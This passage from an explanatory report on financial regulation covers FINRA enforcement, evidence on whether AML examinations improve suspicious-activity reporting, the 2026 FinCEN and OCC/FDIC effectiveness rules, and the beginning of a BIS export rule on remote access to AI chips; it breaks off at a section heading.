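| Revere Securities | $75,000, 2017 | $800,000, 2026 |
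| A Miami broker-dealer with a Swiss bank affiliate | $800,000, 2018 | $650,000, 2025 |

The Miami firm paid less the second time for what National Law Review's *FINRA Enforcement's Alive and Well* (2025) describes as similar violations.

Revere, a New York firm, settled in October 2026 over its work on small initial public offerings (IPOs), in which companies first sell shares to the public (Price, 2026, *FINRA Says Broker Enabled 'Ramp-And-Dump' IPO Schemes*). In a ramp-and-dump scheme, a group of traders drives up the price of a thinly traded stock and sells to other investors before the price collapses.

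The White Law Group's *Revere Securities*, a page by a law firm that seeks investors as clients, summarizes FINRA's findings about the broker-dealer. In one 2023 offering, Revere allocated nearly all its shares, worth more than $1.5 million, to eight accounts in Australia. Four of the customers reported being unemployed and earning over $200,000 a year. The stock rose 318% on its first day and then lost more than half its value. All eight customers sold on the first day. In another offering, 18 customers asked to sell within 13 minutes of each other.

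Revere looked for such patterns only by reading through each day's list of trades. FINRA had called that method inadequate in 2017, yet Revere did not start adding automated surveillance until late 2025. Revere also skipped its independent AML tests in 2022 and 2023. Between 2017 and 2025, FINRA fined Revere twice over other matters, including mislabeled orders in IPOs, so FINRA staff dealt with the firm repeatedly while it still relied on manual review.

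These cases show that a known fault can remain for eight years after a settlement unless someone goes back to check that specific fault. Like the public cases against banks, they cannot be used to estimate how often a first warning works.

### What firms gain and lose with FINRA as examiner

FINRA has information that a bank examiner lacks. It monitors trading in the stock and options markets itself, so it can see 18 accounts selling together even if the broker's alerts and staff missed it. It has no such advantage with wire transfers, which do not pass through those markets. At UBS, FINRA depended on the firm's records, as any other examiner would.

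FINRA's funding protects its AML examinations from competition with other government tasks, unlike the IRS's BSA examinations. FINRA can also impose small fines, which the IRS examiners cannot. For example, it fined Banyan Securities $15,000 for doing no independent AML testing from at least 2018 and gave the firm 90 days to run a test.

The small size of such fines is a weakness. If each annual test would have cost an assumed $3,000, a firm that skipped six would have saved $18,000, more than its fine. In November 2026 FINRA fined a larger broker $4.2 million for approving more than 120,000 accounts without a reasonable basis for knowing who the customers were. More than 50 applicants had submitted a landscape photograph as identification, according to A&O Shearman's *FINRA Fines Brokerage Firm $4.2 Million* (2026). CNA's *Webull fined $4.2 million over compliance failures, FINRA says* identifies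 the firm as Webull. The fine, which also covered other violations, comes to at most $35 per account.

Critics could attribute small fines to capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates. FINRA's members fund it, which gives it a reason not to drive them out of business. The two largest cases do not support a simple version of this charge, since FINRA's fines against UBS and Canaccord matched the SEC's. But the regulators coordinated those settlements, and FINRA may be more lenient when it acts alone against a small firm. Critics could also suspect the opposite, that FINRA fines firms to raise money, so FINRA limits what it can spend fines on and publishes how it uses them each year.

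FINRA appeared open in 2026 to outside recommendations that could give firms more transparency, more chances to defend themselves early and easier credit for cooperating, according to Law360's *FINRA Report Signals Quicker, Clearer Enforcement Ahead*.

### The constitutional challenge

FINRA's critics also argue that a private body should not have these powers at all. The New Civil Liberties Alliance, a legal campaign group, makes this case in *NCLA Asks Fourth Circuit to Shutter FINRA's Illegal 'Private' Enforcement Regime* (2026). FINRA maintains that most constitutional limits on government do not bind it because it is private, yet it investigates and punishes people for breaking federal law. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, a private body can exercise government power only under close government supervision. The group argues that the SEC provides almost no supervision while a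 case is under way, and that FINRA must accept either the limits on government or much tighter control. A self-regulatory body for compute providers would face the same choice if it could punish its members under federal law.

The group's example is Frank Black, who ran a securities firm in North Carolina. By its account, FINRA took four years to investigate him and his firm and impose sanctions of more than $70,000. The SEC took another four years to decide his appeal. Two more years passed while FINRA reconsidered part of the case and the SEC ruled again. No judge or jury outside the two bodies heard the merits in that time.

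Courts have so far left FINRA's disciplinary system in place. Eric Smith, who founded a financial consulting company, argued that FINRA had no authority over him because he had never registered with it. On June 16, 2026, the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against him but raised doubts about deciding such cases without a jury (InvestmentNews, *Court rules firm owner can't dodge FINRA, then flags jury-trial doubts*, 2026). In July the court declined to rehear what appears to be the same case (Bantz, *6th Circ. Won't Rehear Mark Cuban-Backed FINRA Challenge*, 2026). In October a broker whom FINRA had penalized asked the Supreme Court to hear a challenge to FINRA's in-house fines, arguing that raising his constitutional objections with the SEC first would have been "futile" (Corso, *Justices Urged To Hear Case Targeting FINRA Enforcement*, 2026).

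A ruling against FINRA would not remove brokers' duty to run an AML program, because FinCEN's regulations impose it directly, and the SEC could still examine brokers. But cases could take much longer if the SEC had to approve each sanction before it took effect. By the campaign group's own account, the SEC took as long to decide Black's first appeal as FINRA had taken to investigate and penalize him.

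## Evidence on whether examinations produce detection or paperwork

Banks and their trade groups have long argued that examinations reward the wrong work. Regulators can punish a bank for a missing document or an unfiled SAR, but they don't fine banks for filing SARs that nobody needs. Compliance staff therefore spend their time on whatever examiners can count. An analyst at Larkfield, the invented bank, might use a spare hour to write a fuller note on an innocent alert she has just closed, or to look into a customer the software never flagged. Examiners may well read the note but are unlikely to ask about the customer.

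*Testimony of Greg Baer*, delivered to the Senate Banking Committee for a bank trade group in January 2018, claimed that fewer than 10% of suspicious activity reports (SARs) led to any follow-up, and that in some categories almost none did. JD Supra's *Regulators Spar Over BSA Reporting Thresholds and Regulatory Review for FinCEN* gives the common name for the problem, "defensive filing", in which banks file reports of little value to the police because they fear a penalty for not filing.

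Researchers can test whether pressure from regulators leads banks to file more reports, and whether the extra reports are worse than the ones banks already filed. It is harder to test whether paperwork takes time away from detection, because outsiders rarely see how a bank's analysts spend their hours.

### How fines can make reports less useful

*A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts 2006) models the problem and takes its name from the fable of the boy whose false alarms taught people to ignore him. In the model, a payment is laundering with probability α. A bank that pays to monitor the payment gets a signal, high or low, that is right with probability δ. The bank then decides whether to report. Investigators see only whether the bank filed a report, not the signal, and use that to decide how hard to look. If they prove that an unreported payment was laundering, the bank pays a fine, F. Reporting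 an innocent payment costs the bank only the filing cost, c.

When the signal is low, the bank has to weigh the cost of filing against the risk of a fine. It stays silent only if

β₀ × I₀ × F ≤ c,

where β₀ is the chance that a payment with a low signal is laundering, and I₀ is the chance that investigators uncover the truth about a payment that nobody reported.

Suppose a bank handles 10,000 payments, 100 of them laundering, and its signal is right 90% of the time. The signal will be high for 90 of the laundering payments and 990 innocent ones. If the bank reports only these, investigators receive 1,080 reports, and one in 12 concerns laundering. Among the payments with a low signal, one in 892 involves laundering.

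Suppose a report costs $100 to file and investigators uncover the truth about 1% of unreported payments. If the fine is F, the bank's expected fine for not reporting a payment with a low signal is F ÷ 89,200. Not filing therefore costs the bank less than filing until the fine reaches about $8.9 million. Above that, the bank does best to report all 10,000 payments.

The model's investigators would uncover the truth about roughly 890 payments whether the bank reports selectively or reports everything. When it reports selectively, they concentrate on the reported payments and catch 67 of the 100 that are laundering. They catch only about nine when it reports everything, the same as if it had reported nothing, because the reports no longer help them choose which payments to investigate.

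A fine can also be too small to make monitoring worthwhile for the bank. If monitoring costs $1 a payment, the fine would have to be at least about $130,000.

Takáts suggests lowering fines, promising banks that report well a period without fines, or charging banks a fee for each report. The government could return the fees to the industry as a whole. He also finds that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful, because investigators would already be looking harder and banks would fear the same fine more.

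The model leaves out two things that matter in practice. A SAR includes a written account of what the bank saw, so it gives investigators more than a yes or no. Many users also search FinCEN's database for a name they already have, and a pointless report about someone else does not hinder that search. Excess reports do more harm to teams that read SARs to find new cases.

Takáts's data fit his model but do not prove it. FinCEN's fines for neglecting SAR duties rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. Banks' filings grew by about 20,400 a year between 1997 and 2000 and by about 44,500 a year between 2001 and 2004, while federal money-laundering prosecutions fell after 1999. But the terrorist attacks of 2001 led to changes in the law and in federal agencies' priorities during the same period, and he had no comparison group of banks that faced lower fines.

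### What the growth in SARs can show

Suspicious activity report (SAR) filings have roughly doubled since 2018, when FinCEN received over 2.1 million (ABA Banking Journal, 2019). Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026) puts the total for calendar 2025 at more than 4.1 million, up 8% in a year. Banks, savings associations and credit unions filed about 2.2 million of them.

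FinCEN's fiscal-year count is higher, at 4.8 million in 2025, and grew only about 2% in the latest year. The two counts differ by more than the three-month gap between fiscal and calendar years would explain, so it is safer to compare each count only with its own figures for other years.

Defensive filing would produce growth like this, but so would more fraud, more electronic payments or better software. A few companies can also move the national total. FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2024* (2025) shows that the ten largest filers submitted about 45% of that year's SARs, an average of more than 200,000 each. If one of them set its software to flag more transactions, the national total would rise even without more suspicious activity.

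### How many reports anyone uses

The critics' best-known figure comes from a 2018 study by the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks. The study, described in the institute's *Getting to Effectiveness*, examined the resources that banks devote to compliance and whether those resources help law enforcement. It reported that the participating banks filed more than 640,000 SARs in 2017 and that about 4% of them led to follow-up from law enforcement. American Action Forum's *Anti-Money Laundering Regulation* adds that the banks spent $2.4 billion and employed 14,000 people on AML compliance.

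If these figures cover the same banks and the same year, the banks spent about $3,750 per SAR filed and $94,000 per SAR that drew follow-up. Both averages overstate the cost of reporting because the money also paid for identity checks, cash reports and other duties.

The 4% figure probably understates how often investigators use the reports. A bank can count only the follow-up it hears about, such as a subpoena or a call from an agent. An agent who finds a SAR in FinCEN's database, reads it and drops a suspect from an inquiry has no need to tell the bank. The study also looked at reports less than two years old, so it missed any later use.

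GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020) surveyed staff at six federal law enforcement agencies about their use of BSA reports. More than 72% had used them in investigations between 2015 and 2018, and those users most often found them helpful for identifying new subjects. GAO also thought that some agencies without direct access to the BSA database might be underusing it.

The 72% and the 4% can both be right. If banks filed 10,000 reports and 72 of 100 agents each used five that no other agent used, 72% of agents would use the reports, but only 3.6% of the reports would be used.

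FinCEN also surveys people who search its database, and about 1,400 responded in fiscal 2025. Of these, 90% said the data helped them identify new leads, and 86% said they had used it to open an investigation or examination. FinCEN cautions that the response rate was below 80% and that it did not check whether respondents differed from nonrespondents. People who search a database for their work are also likely to be the ones who find it useful.

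The Federal Bureau of Investigation's figures come closer to counting suspicious activity reports (SARs). In fiscal 2025, about 20,100 SARs, or 0.4% of the year's filings, named subjects of investigations in five of its programs. That figure covers only one agency, and a SAR that named a subject did not necessarily help the investigation.

### Reports that become useful later

Defenders of the system reply that a report can become useful long after a bank files it. A SAR about the equipment distributor with the unexplained overseas payments might be no use in the year the bank files it, but turn up five years later when an agent searches for one of the senders. If the bank had filed only reports it expected the police to act on quickly, the agent would not have found this one.

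Large cases seem to draw on many reports. Law enforcement agencies nominated 37 successful prosecutions for FinCEN's 2025 awards. By FinCEN's count, investigators reviewed 16,172 BSA reports in those cases, or about 437 per case. Agencies chose these cases to showcase their work, so an ordinary investigation probably uses far fewer. The total also does not separate reports that decided a case from those that an agent merely read.

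Almost any report could become useful one day, so the case for keeping old reports weakens as volume grows. If possible future use were enough reason to file, banks should report every payment, as they do in the crying-wolf model. A better test would follow a random sample of SARs for ten years and count how many gave investigators new information for a case. Comparing SARs filed on weak suspicion with those filed on strong suspicion would show whether the doubtful ones were worth the effort.

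Defenders also point to deterrence. A launderer who avoids a bank because it checks its customers never appears in that bank's reports, so a successful program could file fewer SARs than a failing one. The laundering networks that used TD Bank are some evidence that criminals notice weak controls. But a launderer deterred by one bank may open an account at another, in which case the first bank's controls protect that bank without reducing laundering.

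### What compliance costs

Data on compliance costs are more limited than the debate over them suggests. GAO found that the cost of complying with the BSA varied among banks, so an average from the largest banks is a poor guide to what a community bank spends.

The government knows even less about other firms. FinCEN planned to survey casinos, money services businesses, insurers, dealers in precious metals and other nonbanks about what anti-money-laundering compliance costs them. According to American Banker's *Fincen seeks comment on costs of nonbank AML compliance*, it expected 279,715 firms to spend eight hours each on the answers, which would have come to 2.2 million hours in total.

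FinCEN later cut the survey back to a pilot that trade associations would send to money services businesses. Orrick (2026) reports that the Treasury will not use the answers for supervision or enforcement, but may use them to justify lighter rules. The Treasury Department (2026) took comments on the plan until May 28. The pilot will probably miss many of the smallest shops, which may not belong to a trade association. Firms that expect their answers to lead to lighter rules also have a reason to report high costs. Even a perfect survey of costs would not measure what the spending detects, which a regulator also needs to know.

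### Inspections at Italian banks

*The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) studies how inspections affect the banks that receive them, which neither the SAR counts nor the surveys show. It uses quarterly data for 2012 and 2013 on 736 banks in Italy, where the central bank and the financial intelligence unit (Italy's counterpart to FinCEN) both inspect banks. The authorities inspected 325 of the 736 banks in those two years, and 192 of the inspections led to a disciplinary step, such as a reprimand letter or a proposed fine.

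Inspected banks filed an average of 22 suspicious transaction reports a quarter before the visit and 40 afterward. A simple before-and-after comparison would have been misleading, because the authorities may have picked banks whose reporting was already changing. Gara and colleagues therefore compared the change at each inspected bank with the change over the same quarters at uninspected banks, giving more weight to those that resembled the inspected ones in size, region, past reporting and other features.

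In this comparison, an inspection raised a bank's filings by about 18%, or 3.6 reports a quarter. Banks also became about 8 percentage points more likely to file at least one report in a quarter. Large banks responded more than small ones.

The researchers could test the quality of the reports because the intelligence unit rates each one's risk from 0 to 5, using an algorithm and its analysts' judgment. Reports rated 0 to 2 rose by about 1.6 a quarter and those rated 3 to 5 by about 1.7. The share with high ratings did not change by a statistically significant amount. If banks had been filing needless reports, most of the extra ones would have had low ratings.

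Nearly all the increase came from inspections that led to a disciplinary step. These added about four more reports a quarter than other inspections, which had no clear effect. A bank that hears nothing after a visit can reasonably conclude that its reporting is good enough. Similarly, the small American businesses that received only letters from the IRS went on to repeat their violations.

Banks also rate the risk of their own reports. After an inspection, the number of reports they rated high-risk rose by 17%, while the number they rated low-risk rose by only 7%. The intelligence unit's ratings showed no such shift. Gara and colleagues suggest that banks may really have become better at finding risky payments, or may have wanted to look as if they had, which would be a small example of what the critics describe.

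The published version, *Anti-money-laundering oversight and banks' reporting of suspicious transactions* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2024), adds data on what investigators did with the reports. The increase again included reports that mattered to investigators. The paper also gives suggestive evidence that banks both worked harder and became better at screening.

This is the strongest evidence against a simple version of the crowding-out argument, but inspectors did not choose banks at random, and matching can correct only for differences that appear in the data. The researchers also work for the two authorities whose inspections they evaluated. A high rating is an official's opinion, which may differ from what a court would find.

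The biggest doubt is whether the result would hold in the United States. Italian banks filed about 56,000 reports a year during the study period. American banks and credit unions filed 39 times as many in 2025, or roughly seven times as many per person. In the crying-wolf model, more pressure improves information at first and then makes it worse. Italy may have been at a point where more pressure still helped, and American banks may have passed it. An earlier comparison by Unger and van Waarden, summarized by Gara and colleagues, supports this possibility. When the Netherlands and the United States moved toward risk-based rules, reports became more informative in the Netherlands, where supervisors rely more on education, but only more numerous in the United States, where they rely more on sanctions.

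### Posing as customers

A tester who poses as a customer knows in advance how a firm should respond. In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman used this method to test firms that set up shell companies. Shell companies have no real business of their own and can hide who owns money. International standards require the firms that set them up to find out who is really behind each company.

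*Global Shell Games* (2014), a Global Anticorruption Blog post by one of the researchers, describes a study in which a team sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 firms in 182 countries, asking for an untraceable company. The team posed as 21 invented customers to see whether firms asked more questions of riskier ones. Some customers presented little risk, while others resembled would-be money launderers, corrupt officials or people financing terrorism. A university ethics board approved the study, according to Findley, Nielson and Sharman's *Using Field Experiments in International Relations* (2013).

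Many firms were willing to sell a company without proper identification. The blog post calls the findings "worrying" and says there is good reason to doubt that governments really enforce the standards.

The team repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021, bringing the total to over 12,000 requests. Findley, Haberly and colleagues (2022) compare the results with a database of how countries' rules changed between 1990 and 2015. This can show whether a stricter law changes what customers encounter. A review of the laws alone would rate a country as if its firms followed every rule.

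Most of the other evidence depends on an investigator's opinion of what is suspicious, as when a bank reviews a sample of payments that its software missed. This experiment avoids that problem because the researchers knew who was asking and what a firm should have requested.

The experiment covers only the first step, the email reply, and a firm that asks for nothing at first might ask for a passport before it completes the paperwork. It also did not test how firms handle customers with genuine documents and criminal money, like those who used TD Bank. It tested firms whether or not anyone had examined them, so it cannot show whether examinations would have improved their answers.

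### Measuring detection without knowing how much crime there is

Measuring the share of laundering that banks detect requires knowing how much laundering there is, and the usual estimate, between 2% and 5% of the world's economic output, is too wide for that purpose. If a country's banks detected $1 billion of laundering and the true total were between $20 billion and $50 billion, they would be catching between 2% and 5% of it. If inspections then raised the amount detected by 18%, as they raised filings in Italy, the range would become 2.4% to 5.9%, which overlaps the first range too much to show an improvement.

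Takáts accepts that laundering is hidden and that no one can estimate its volume precisely. His evidence depends on the assumption that this volume stayed about the same while filings rose. The lack of a precise estimate would also make it hard to judge AML programs by their results, as FinCEN proposed doing in 2026.

Comparing firms can still reveal the effect of an examination, because the unknown total matters less when two groups have similar customers. The IRS could make such a comparison among money transmitters, since it visits only a small share of them each year. It could examine 400 shops chosen at random and leave another 400 alone. Some months later, testers posing as customers could ask each shop to send $3,000, the amount at which a transmitter must keep a record of the transfer. The money would go to an account the government controls, so the test would cost little beyond fees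 and staff time.

If 60% of the examined shops took the required details and 45% of the others did, the difference would be 15 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 7. That would be good evidence that examinations improve screening at the counter. To find out whether they also crowd out detection, some testers could split a larger sum among several agents of the same transmitter and see whether its central systems flagged the payments. If examined firms took the details more often but flagged fewer split payments, critics would have evidence, which they now lack, that examinations crowd out detection.

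## The 2026 proposals to judge programs by results

In April 2026, FinCEN proposed a rule that would count a bank's anti-money-laundering program as effective if the bank designed it properly and followed it. FinCEN presents the rule as a move from technical compliance to effectiveness. Such a move would answer the complaint that examinations reward paperwork, but the proposal does not measure what a program detects.

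The rule is not yet in force. In late October 2026, Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) still treated it as a proposal. FinCEN plans to give firms 12 months to comply after it issues a final rule, so the existing rules should apply until at least late 2027.

### Two earlier versions

In September 2020 FinCEN asked the public whether an effective program should be one that does three things:

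- It identifies, assesses and reasonably mitigates the risk of illicit finance.
- It complies with the BSA's record-keeping and reporting rules.
- It gives the government information with "a high degree of usefulness".

The third item would have made a result part of the definition, but regulators would still have needed a way to measure usefulness. FinCEN received 111 comments. Many supported the general goals, but commenters also worried about the cost of rebuilding their programs around national priorities. Congress then passed the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020, which superseded many of FinCEN's ideas.

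The next version, in July 2024, would have required each firm to base its program on a formal risk assessment, take account of the reports it had already filed, have its board approve and oversee the program, and comply within six months. Commenters objected that the assessment would be a "check-the-box" exercise for firms that already assessed their risks. They also feared that examiners would penalize firms for moving staff away from low-risk customers, because the draft only said that a program should take higher and lower risks "into account", wording that no commenter supported.

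FinCEN has withdrawn its 2024 proposal, and the 2026 one adopts much of what commenters asked for. It uses the 2020 Act's wording on directing more attention and resources toward higher-risk customers. Senior managers could approve the program instead of the board. The compliance officer would have to be in the United States, but other staff could work abroad.

### What "effective" means

Under the 2026 text, a bank has an effective program if it establishes and maintains one. To establish a program, it must adopt the parts already required, except that customer due diligence becomes one of the internal controls. The controls must be "reasonably designed" to comply with the BSA and to reduce the risks the bank has identified. To maintain the program, the bank must carry it out "in all material respects".

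Neither requirement addresses what share of suspicious activity the bank misses or whether investigators use its reports. FinCEN warns against "paper programs", which appear to meet the rule's terms but do little to detect laundering. Its safeguard against them is the requirement that a program be reasonably designed. A program fails this requirement if the bank's testing shows that a new type of customer is high-risk and the bank keeps treating it as low-risk. This covers a bank that ignores evidence of a weakness, but the text does not require below-threshold sampling or any other specific test that would produce such evidence.

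When deciding whether to act against a bank, FinCEN's director would consider whether it had given law enforcement highly useful information, done proactive analysis, or used artificial intelligence and other advanced tools effectively. Good results could therefore help a bank facing possible enforcement, but a bank would not break the rule just because its reports helped nobody. Banks would also struggle to make their reports useful without knowing which ones investigators used. Mondaq lists better information from law enforcement on this point among the reforms missing from the proposal.

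### When regulators could act

Regulators could act much as they do now against a bank that had not properly established a program. If a bank had established one but carried it out badly, they could take major action only over a "significant or systemic" failure. This limit would apply to FinCEN's enforcement actions and to significant supervisory actions that the bank agencies take under authority delegated by FinCEN.

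FinCEN's examples of serious failures include ignoring repeated warnings, providing so few resources that staff do not perform controls on time, and running monitoring systems that miss material volumes of transactions. By those standards, Bank of America and TD Bank would probably still have faced action.

The limit would cover only the duty to have a program, so FinCEN could still penalize a bank for failing to file SARs. It would also leave criminal liability unchanged. As proposed, it would protect only banks, though FinCEN has asked whether to extend it to other firms.

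In its explanation of the rule, FinCEN adds that examiners should not substitute their "own subjective judgment" for a bank's. That instruction is not in the proposed regulation itself, so it would carry less legal weight. Examiners would still check whether a bank's decisions about resources followed from a reasonable risk assessment, and whether the bank knew or should have known that a shortage was undermining its controls. The examination manual already tells examiners to accept most individual SAR decisions, and FinCEN would extend similar deference to how a bank divides its staff and attention.

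FinCEN gives the same advice about auditors, where it could do more harm. An auditor who investigates a sample of customers the software did not flag has to judge which ones are suspicious, so a bank could dismiss the findings as the auditor's opinion. FinCEN wants auditors to use objective criteria, which a bank could provide by agreeing with its auditor beforehand on how to choose the sample and what share of missed reports would be unacceptable.

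### Consulting FinCEN first

A bank agency would have to give FinCEN at least 30 days' written notice before taking significant supervisory action under delegated authority. It would send the relevant parts of its draft report and the examiners' working papers, and consider the views of FinCEN's director. The agency could still go ahead if the director disagreed.

The requirement would cover any written finding of a deficiency that told the bank what to correct and called for significant or programmatic repairs. It would not cover examiners' suggestions or informal comments. An agency could shorten the notice period to deal with an unsafe or unsound practice.

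FinCEN has good reason to want a say, because it can see how investigators use a bank's reports, which examiners generally cannot. Its involvement could also reduce differences among the agencies. But FinCEN accepts that consultation adds a layer of review, and it has asked whether to limit the requirement to banks with at least $10 billion in assets.

The Federal Reserve did not join the other agencies' April proposal. According to Davis Polk, the Fed's board voted 6 to 1 on July 7 to issue its own proposal, which resembles FinCEN's in most respects but omits the consultation requirement. It would cover 858 institutions, according to Orrick's *Fed proposes risk-based BSA/AML program requirements for supervised banks* (2026). The comment period ended on September 7. If both proposals became final as written, the OCC would have to consult FinCEN about a failure in a national bank's anti-money-laundering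 program, but the Fed would not have to do so for the same failure at a state bank it supervises.

### The OCC and FDIC rule on supervisory criticisms

The OCC and FDIC have already narrowed what their own examiners can criticize. Their rule took effect on November 2, 2026, and applies to bank supervision generally. It changes the use of a matter requiring attention, a written criticism that a bank must correct. Examiners can now issue one on any of three grounds, as Mondaq (2026) explains:

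- A practice is contrary to prudent banking and could reasonably be expected to cause material financial harm.
- A practice has already caused material financial harm.
- The bank has actually violated a banking or banking-related law or regulation.

Financial harm means damage to things like the bank's capital, earnings or liquidity, or a risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund. The rule also ties the definition of an "unsafe or unsound practice", a traditional ground for formal action, to material financial harm.

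Money laundering often fits this test badly. Launderers' deposits can be profitable for a bank, and the main victims are outside it. An examiner could argue that weak controls expose a bank to a large fine, and TD Bank's $3 billion in penalties would support the argument, but the harm must be more than speculative.

The third ground is therefore the important one for AML programs. Federal banking law and the OCC's and FDIC's own regulations require banks to have a program, so violating that requirement should almost certainly qualify without proof of financial harm. The rule also cannot override the statute that makes some orders mandatory.

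Examiners lose more of their power over weaknesses that fall short of a violation. If such a weakness has no link to financial harm, they can now make only a "supervisory observation". The bank doesn't have to fix the weakness or show the observation to its board, and examiners cannot demand a plan or track whether the bank fixes the weakness. An uncorrected observation is also unlikely to count as a reported problem that leads to a mandatory order at the next examination.

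The OCC has proposed going further by limiting violation-based criticisms to "substantive" violations, meaning those that could meaningfully affect a bank or its customers. That wording leaves out the victims of launderers who use the bank. But the proposal's five categories include systemic violations, so it would still cover a widespread monitoring failure.

FinCEN's proposal would strengthen the effect of the OCC and FDIC rule. A bank would have to follow its program only in material respects, so a small lapse would no longer violate the program requirement. Under the OCC and FDIC rule, examiners would then have to show financial harm or a violation of some other law before they could require the bank to correct the lapse.

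### The arguments for and against

Supporters want examiners to stop treating every lapse alike. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has criticized a "zero-tolerance focus on process and documentation", and FinCEN (2026) promises less "check-the-box" work. Firms that commented on the earlier versions said they could not safely move staff to higher-risk work if examiners might still criticize gaps in lower-risk work. Their concern is reasonable, because the law directs banks to set priorities but they have had no clear protection when they do.

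The benefits depend on what banks do with the time they save. FinCEN expects banks to spend about the same amount on compliance in total, but more effectively, as they shift money to higher risks. A bank that cares about detection might do that, but TD Bank's managers, who kept the compliance budget flat while risks grew, might have treated the new freedom as a reason to cut spending.

Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr opposed the Fed's version because it introduced "a new, undefined standard" for criticisms and enforcement. He also worried about unknown effects on the Fed's ability to substantiate that a bank's program complies with the rule, according to WilmerHale's *Federal Reserve Follows (To a Degree) FinCEN and Other Banking Agencies* (2026). Both FinCEN and the Fed have asked whether "significant or systemic" needs clarification, which supports his concern about the wording. A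 precise definition could also help banks, since examiners could otherwise interpret the phrase inconsistently.

A higher bar would also remove some early warnings. The FDIC says most of the banks it supervises correct BSA deficiencies without a formal order, which suggests that ordinary criticism often works. Regulators may save little by giving up that criticism and waiting for a failure large enough to justify an order.

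### A bank with good documents and weak detection

Corvale, a hypothetical national bank, has every document an examiner could request. Its board approved the program, its risk assessment is up to date, its compliance officer is qualified, and its staff have completed their training. Each year an auditor confirms that employees follow the procedures.

Corvale's software opens a case only when a customer's alerts pass a certain score. Managers set that score so that 12 analysts could handle the cases, about 3,000 a year. Another 1,000 groups of alerts fall just below it each year. Of these, 40% would warrant a SAR, so Corvale fails to file about 400 reports a year. Four more analysts could investigate all 1,000.

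Under the old approach, an examiner who sampled completed cases would find careful work. The manual also tells examiners to ask how the bank chose its threshold and who validated it, and Corvale would pass if they didn't ask. If they did, they could require Corvale to justify or change the threshold, and the OCC would have to issue an order if the bank ignored a reported problem until the next examination.

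The likely result under the new approach depends on what Corvale knows:

| Situation | Before November 2026 | Under the OCC rule and FinCEN's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Corvale has never tested below its line | A required correction if examiners question the threshold | Probably an observation that Corvale can ignore, unless examiners show that the design is unreasonable |
| Corvale found the 40% and kept the line | A required correction, or an order if the weakness makes the program ineffective | Probably a failure to establish a program, which can lead to an order |
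| A software fault also hides a large share of wires | A required correction or an order, depending on the effect | Major action if the failure is significant or systemic |

In the first case, Corvale would argue that its line reflects a decision about resources, and that FinCEN wants examiners to respect such decisions. The examiner could reply that managers chose the line to fit their staff rather than the bank's risks. The examiner's argument is good, but it would be much stronger with evidence of the missing reports, and Corvale has none. If someone found the 400 missing SARs, FinCEN could penalize the bank for them whether or not its program passed.

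The second case is worse for Corvale because it knew about the problem and did nothing. A bank that tests its threshold and then fixes it would be safest, but a bank that expects to find expensive problems would have a reason not to test. FinCEN could remove that reason by requiring banks to sample below their thresholds and give examiners the results.

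## Customer screening rules for cloud providers and data centers

A company in China cannot legally buy the most advanced American AI chips without a license, but for several years it could apparently rent time on them in another country. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand regularly ranked among the ten largest importers of these chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). On November 19, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers US export controls, put into force a rule restricting large rentals of this kind. Data centers abroad now have to find out who is behind their customers, much as banks do.

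In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to run written programs to identify their foreign customers, and to report when a foreign customer was training a large AI model that could help with malicious hacking. The proposal was still not final, and therefore not binding, in January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order that called for the training reports.

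### What triggers a license

Before November 2026, exporters needed a license to send advanced chips to about 40 countries, or to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or certain other countries, wherever the chips were going. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) adds a license requirement based on who will use the chips remotely. A supplier needs a license if it knows the chips will go to a data center that gives restricted companies access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP". Total processing performance (TPP) measures a chip's computing power in US export rules, and aggregate TPP is the sum across many chips.

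A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. The license requirement covers chips sent to or transferred within foreign countries, so a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia would not trigger it.

Four features give the rule a wide reach:

- It covers chips that a data center already has. If an operator starts renting more than the limit to a restricted company, BIS treats the change as a transfer of the chips, and the operator needs a license.
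- It covers indirect use. A customer from an unrestricted country counts if the operator knows that it is training AI models for a restricted company or supplying models to one.
- It adds up "linked data centers", which share resources and workloads as a single system, so an operator cannot stay under the limit by spreading one customer across several connected sites.
- It has no exception for overseas data centers run by American companies.

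The main exception is for a "commercial recommender system", a tool that only ranks or suggests products, services or content. The supplier or operator must report the restricted company's name, the TPP provided and the checks it made.

### Why 12 million TPP is about 750 chips

The export rules calculate TPP by multiplying a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used to train AI models, can do roughly 2,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. Its TPP is therefore about

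2,000 × 8 = 16,000,

and the limit is equivalent to

12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 chips.

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites the news site TechCrunch for the same figure. It would take 375 newer chips, each with twice the H100's TPP, to reach the limit.

Renting 750 H100s for a full year would cost about $13 million at an assumed $2 an hour per chip, a large contract for a small operator. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the threshold "notably low". The AI Diffusion Rule, a January 2025 regulation that BIS never enforced and has now repealed, would have let companies export more than twice the threshold amount without a license, as a low-volume order.

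Law firms' descriptions leave it unclear whether the limit applies to each restricted company or to all of them combined. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) refers to computing power for "a" restricted company, while WilmerHale refers to the access that restricted "companies" receive. If two unrelated Chinese firms each rent 400 H100s at one site, each uses 6.4 million TPP, which is below the limit, but together they use 12.8 million. A cautious operator would add them together until BIS clarifies the point.

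### What suppliers and data centers must find out

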